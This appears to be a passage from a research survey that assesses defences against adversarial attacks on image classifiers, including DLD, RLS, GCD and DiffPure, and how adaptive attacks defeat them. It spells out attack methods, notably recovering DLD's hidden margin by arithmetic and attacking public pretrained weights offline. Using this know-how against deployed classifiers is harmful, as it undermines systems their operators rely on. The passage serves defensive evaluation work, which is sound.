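Fu and colleagues take 66.3% as DLD's worst-case accuracy. But the tactic in the last row is a weak attack. It leaves even the undefended network with 61.5% accuracy, while plain Square Attack reduces that network's accuracy to 3.1%. Surviving this tactic is therefore poor evidence that DLD would survive a stronger attack.

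### Undoing a known defence

A better attack on DLD follows from its own definition. For true margins L between 0 and 6, the default settings display either 1.8 + 0.7L or 1.8 − 0.3L. Fu and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot tell which curve produced an answer, but the possible values do not overlap:

| True margin | Upper curve | Lower curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
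| 3 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Values above 1.8 come from the upper curve and values below it from the lower one. If an attacker sees 0.6, the true margin must be (1.8 − 0.6)/0.3 = 4. The same calculation works in higher intervals after subtracting the start of the interval. Anyone who knows the interval length and one other setting can therefore recover the true margin from a single answer and run an ordinary attack. None of the four tactics tested does this.

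DLD's protection therefore depends on keeping two numbers secret, which is the kind of weakness Kerckhoffs's principle is meant to prevent. An attacker who doesn't know them could try likely values and check whether the recovered margin changes smoothly between similar images.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) proposes a defence, RLS, with a similar weakness. RLS multiplies all the logits by a new random factor at each query, for example between 0.5 and 10. In the paper's threat model, the attacker sees the scaled logits and knows everything about the method except the factor. Multiplying every logit by the same factor doesn't change AutoAttack's DLR loss, so an attack that uses this loss would test RLS more directly than one that averages repeated answers.

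### The newest defence of this kind

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), which adjusts the output probabilities, without randomness, so that the gradient an attacker would infer points as far as possible from the true one. The predicted label stays the same, and the probabilities should change by no more than 0.5 in total. GCD needs the gradients of the logits for every query, which adds about 15% to inference time.

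On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it lowered the success rate of Square Attack from 99.38% to 30.71% with perturbations of up to 12.75/255. Each attack had 1,000 queries, fewer than the several thousand iterations that Athalye and colleagues treat as a minimum.

Javeri and colleagues found an average angle of about 25° to 28° between the displayed and true directions over 100 attack steps on ten CIFAR-10 images. A small step in a direction 27° off still makes 89% of the progress of a perfectly aimed one. In random search, that angle would cause an attacker to misjudge about 15% of very small trial changes. These errors slow an attack but leave the scores useful, so more queries might well overcome them.

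The adaptive tests of GCD are inconclusive. On ViT-B/16, plain Square Attack succeeded on 33.83% of ImageNet images, while the direction-reversing attack succeeded on 30.12% and one that averaged ten outputs per step succeeded on 24.04%. Averaging is pointless because GCD always gives the same output for the same image. Since both adaptive attacks did worse than the ordinary one, neither exploited anything specific to the defence.

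### Masking alongside real robustness

Few researchers argue at length for the third view, but it follows from what a failed attack can show. If a network keeps 70% accuracy under an attack whose gradients turn out to be useless, its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 70%. Some networks have both obfuscated gradients and some real robustness. The ballot classifier had zero gradients but still kept 100% accuracy under a corrected attack at 8/255. BPDA removed most of the apparent robustness of thermometer encoding with adversarial training, but left 30% accuracy.

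A test by Lucas and colleagues suggests how the two can mix in a diffusion purifier. They made DiffPure add the same noise to every image, or cycle through a few fixed noise patterns, and attacked each version with AutoAttack's Auto-PGD.

| Noise in DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One fixed pattern | 67% |
| Two alternating patterns | 83% |
| New random noise each time | 88% |

With three alternating patterns, accuracy was the same as with random noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from denoising, not from randomness. The 16-point rise from adding one more pattern also suggests that part of the score comes from making the attack less effective, because gradients computed with one pattern are less useful for attacking the model when it uses the other.

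Even the 67% is only an upper bound. Lee and Kim's stronger attack lowered ordinary DiffPure to 46.84%, well below the original claim but still far above zero. It would therefore be unjustified either to dismiss the purifier because it obfuscates gradients or to accept the 88%. *Keep It Real* reached a similar conclusion about learned compression, where one model mainly masked its gradients and another seemed to have a little real robustness.

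Defense-GAN's 55% accuracy under the best attack remains unexplained. The defence may be truly robust because its imperfect search happens to disrupt attacks, or the attack may be too weak.

### What attackers know in practice

Qin et al. and Chen et al. justify their threat model by pointing out that companies often hide their networks and training data, so attackers see only outputs. This is reasonable for some online services but less so for a phone or car, because an attacker can buy the device and try to extract the weights.

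Attackers may also have a hidden network's weights without breaking into anything. The ImageNet experiments by Fu, Dashtbani, Javeri and their colleagues all used pre-trained networks that anyone can download. If a company put one of these behind a defence that changes only the scores, an attacker who recognised the network could run PGD on a private copy. The defence leaves every predicted label unchanged, so the resulting adversarial example would work on the first query.

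It is reasonable to assume that attackers don't know a network's weights only if the developer has trained or substantially altered the network and controls access to it. Assuming that they don't know the defence settings is harder to justify, because researchers publish the code and default settings for most of these methods.

### Attacks that go around the obstacle

AAA, DLD, RLS and GCD all preserve the predicted label, so they leave the decision boundary unchanged. Fu and colleagues say that DLD neither helps nor harms against decision-based attacks, and Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for RLS. Chen and colleagues consider decision-based attacks a smaller threat because these attacks need thousands of queries, compared with dozens for score-based ones.

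At best, misleading scores are useless to an attacker, who must then rely on labels. A service could achieve the same effect by returning only labels, so the case for misleading scores is that honest users still get useful confidence values. The four methods differ in how well they provide them. On CIFAR-10, AAA-sine lowered a network's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.7% to 2.2%, while RLS raised it to 4.0%. On ImageNet, GCD changed the probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, which is above its nominal limit of 0.5 and about twice as much as AAA.

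Transfer attacks can work without the defended network's output scores, and the one that lowered thermometer encoding's accuracy to 67% did not need its gradients either. Chen and colleagues set transfer attacks aside because they usually require the training data. But the attack on defensive distillation by Papernot and colleagues trained its substitute on labels from the target, so hiding the data does not fully prevent such attacks. Input noise might stop a few transferred examples, but noise weak enough to preserve clean accuracy is unlikely to stop most of them.

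### Whether the added cost lasts

Obfuscation does add some work for the attacker. Against AAA-sine on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Dashtbani and colleagues raised the success rate of Square Attack from 45.80% to 81.42% by reversing its direction. Successful attacks then took 2,946 queries on average, compared with 115 for the plain attack on both the defended and the undefended network. Part of this 26-fold increase comes from images on which the plain attack had failed, so it does not mean that every image became 26 times as hard to attack.

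Larger query budgets also weaken the random defences. The table combines results from Dashtbani and colleagues for the same ResNet-18 at 12.75/255. The middle column uses a different random sample of test images, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Defence | Plain attack, 1,000 queries | Plain attack, 10,000 queries | Ten answers averaged per step, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
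| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 56.76% | 89.84% | 82.70% |
| Noise added to logits | 56.51% | 66.19% | 69.91% |
| RLS, factors from 0.5 to 10 | 40.48% | 59.85% | 55.48% |
| RLS, factors from 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.34% | 43.05% | 42.53% |

Averaging barely helps the attacker when the total number of queries stays the same, which supports Qin and colleagues' claim that its effect is limited. But the attacker hardly needs averaging, because with ten times as many queries the plain attack defeats input noise on nine images out of ten. A test with only 1,000 queries would have made input noise look like a much stronger defence.

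Gradient obfuscation adds little work for an attacker by the standards of cryptography, where a slightly longer key can make guessing vastly harder with little extra work for the defender. A defender using obfuscation can't keep increasing the noise without losing clean accuracy or useful scores. A new attack can also suddenly remove most of the attacker's extra work, as happened with random resizing.

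Unlike private computation, queries pass through the defender's system, so the defender can charge for them, limit them or look for suspicious patterns. Fu and colleagues note that detectors which examine past queries force attackers to use fewer of them. A defence that raises the number of queries an attack needs from 100 to 3,000 could make such a detector more effective. But Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread queries over a long period, and the defender then has to store and compare a long history.

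### When obfuscation harms the defender

Obfuscation does the most harm during adversarial training, where it can weaken the inner attack. Defences that change only the final scores or add noise to the input avoid this if developers add them after training, although Qin and colleagues also propose fine-tuning the network on noisy images so that it tolerates stronger noise. This tolerance also makes the network's scores steadier, which helps the attacker and offsets part of the benefit.

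Obfuscation added after training can still make an evaluation unreliable. Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible in defences meant for white-box attackers, partly because fixed noise lets a tester search directly for errors near an image. Randomness also gives an attacker more chances to succeed by resubmitting the same image. If a defence changes only the scores, the tester can avoid the problem by removing the defence, measuring the network under white-box attack, and reporting query-based attack results separately.

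### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Several of the disputes are about facts. An attacker who knows DLD's settings can identify its hidden curve with arithmetic. We don't yet know whether GCD survives more queries or a purpose-built attack, but an experiment could answer that. How much of a masked defence's accuracy is real is also a factual question, even when no available attack is good enough to measure it.

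The dispute over AAA-sine is different because both sides can accept the same measurements and still disagree about which limits on an attacker should count. Athalye and colleagues would call a defence broken if it loses to a known attack 81% of the time, while a company might value it for making each success take thousands of queries. Which limits should count depends partly on the service. A test capped at 1,000 queries is useful if the service reliably cuts attackers off at that point, but unrealistic if they can open new accounts and continue.
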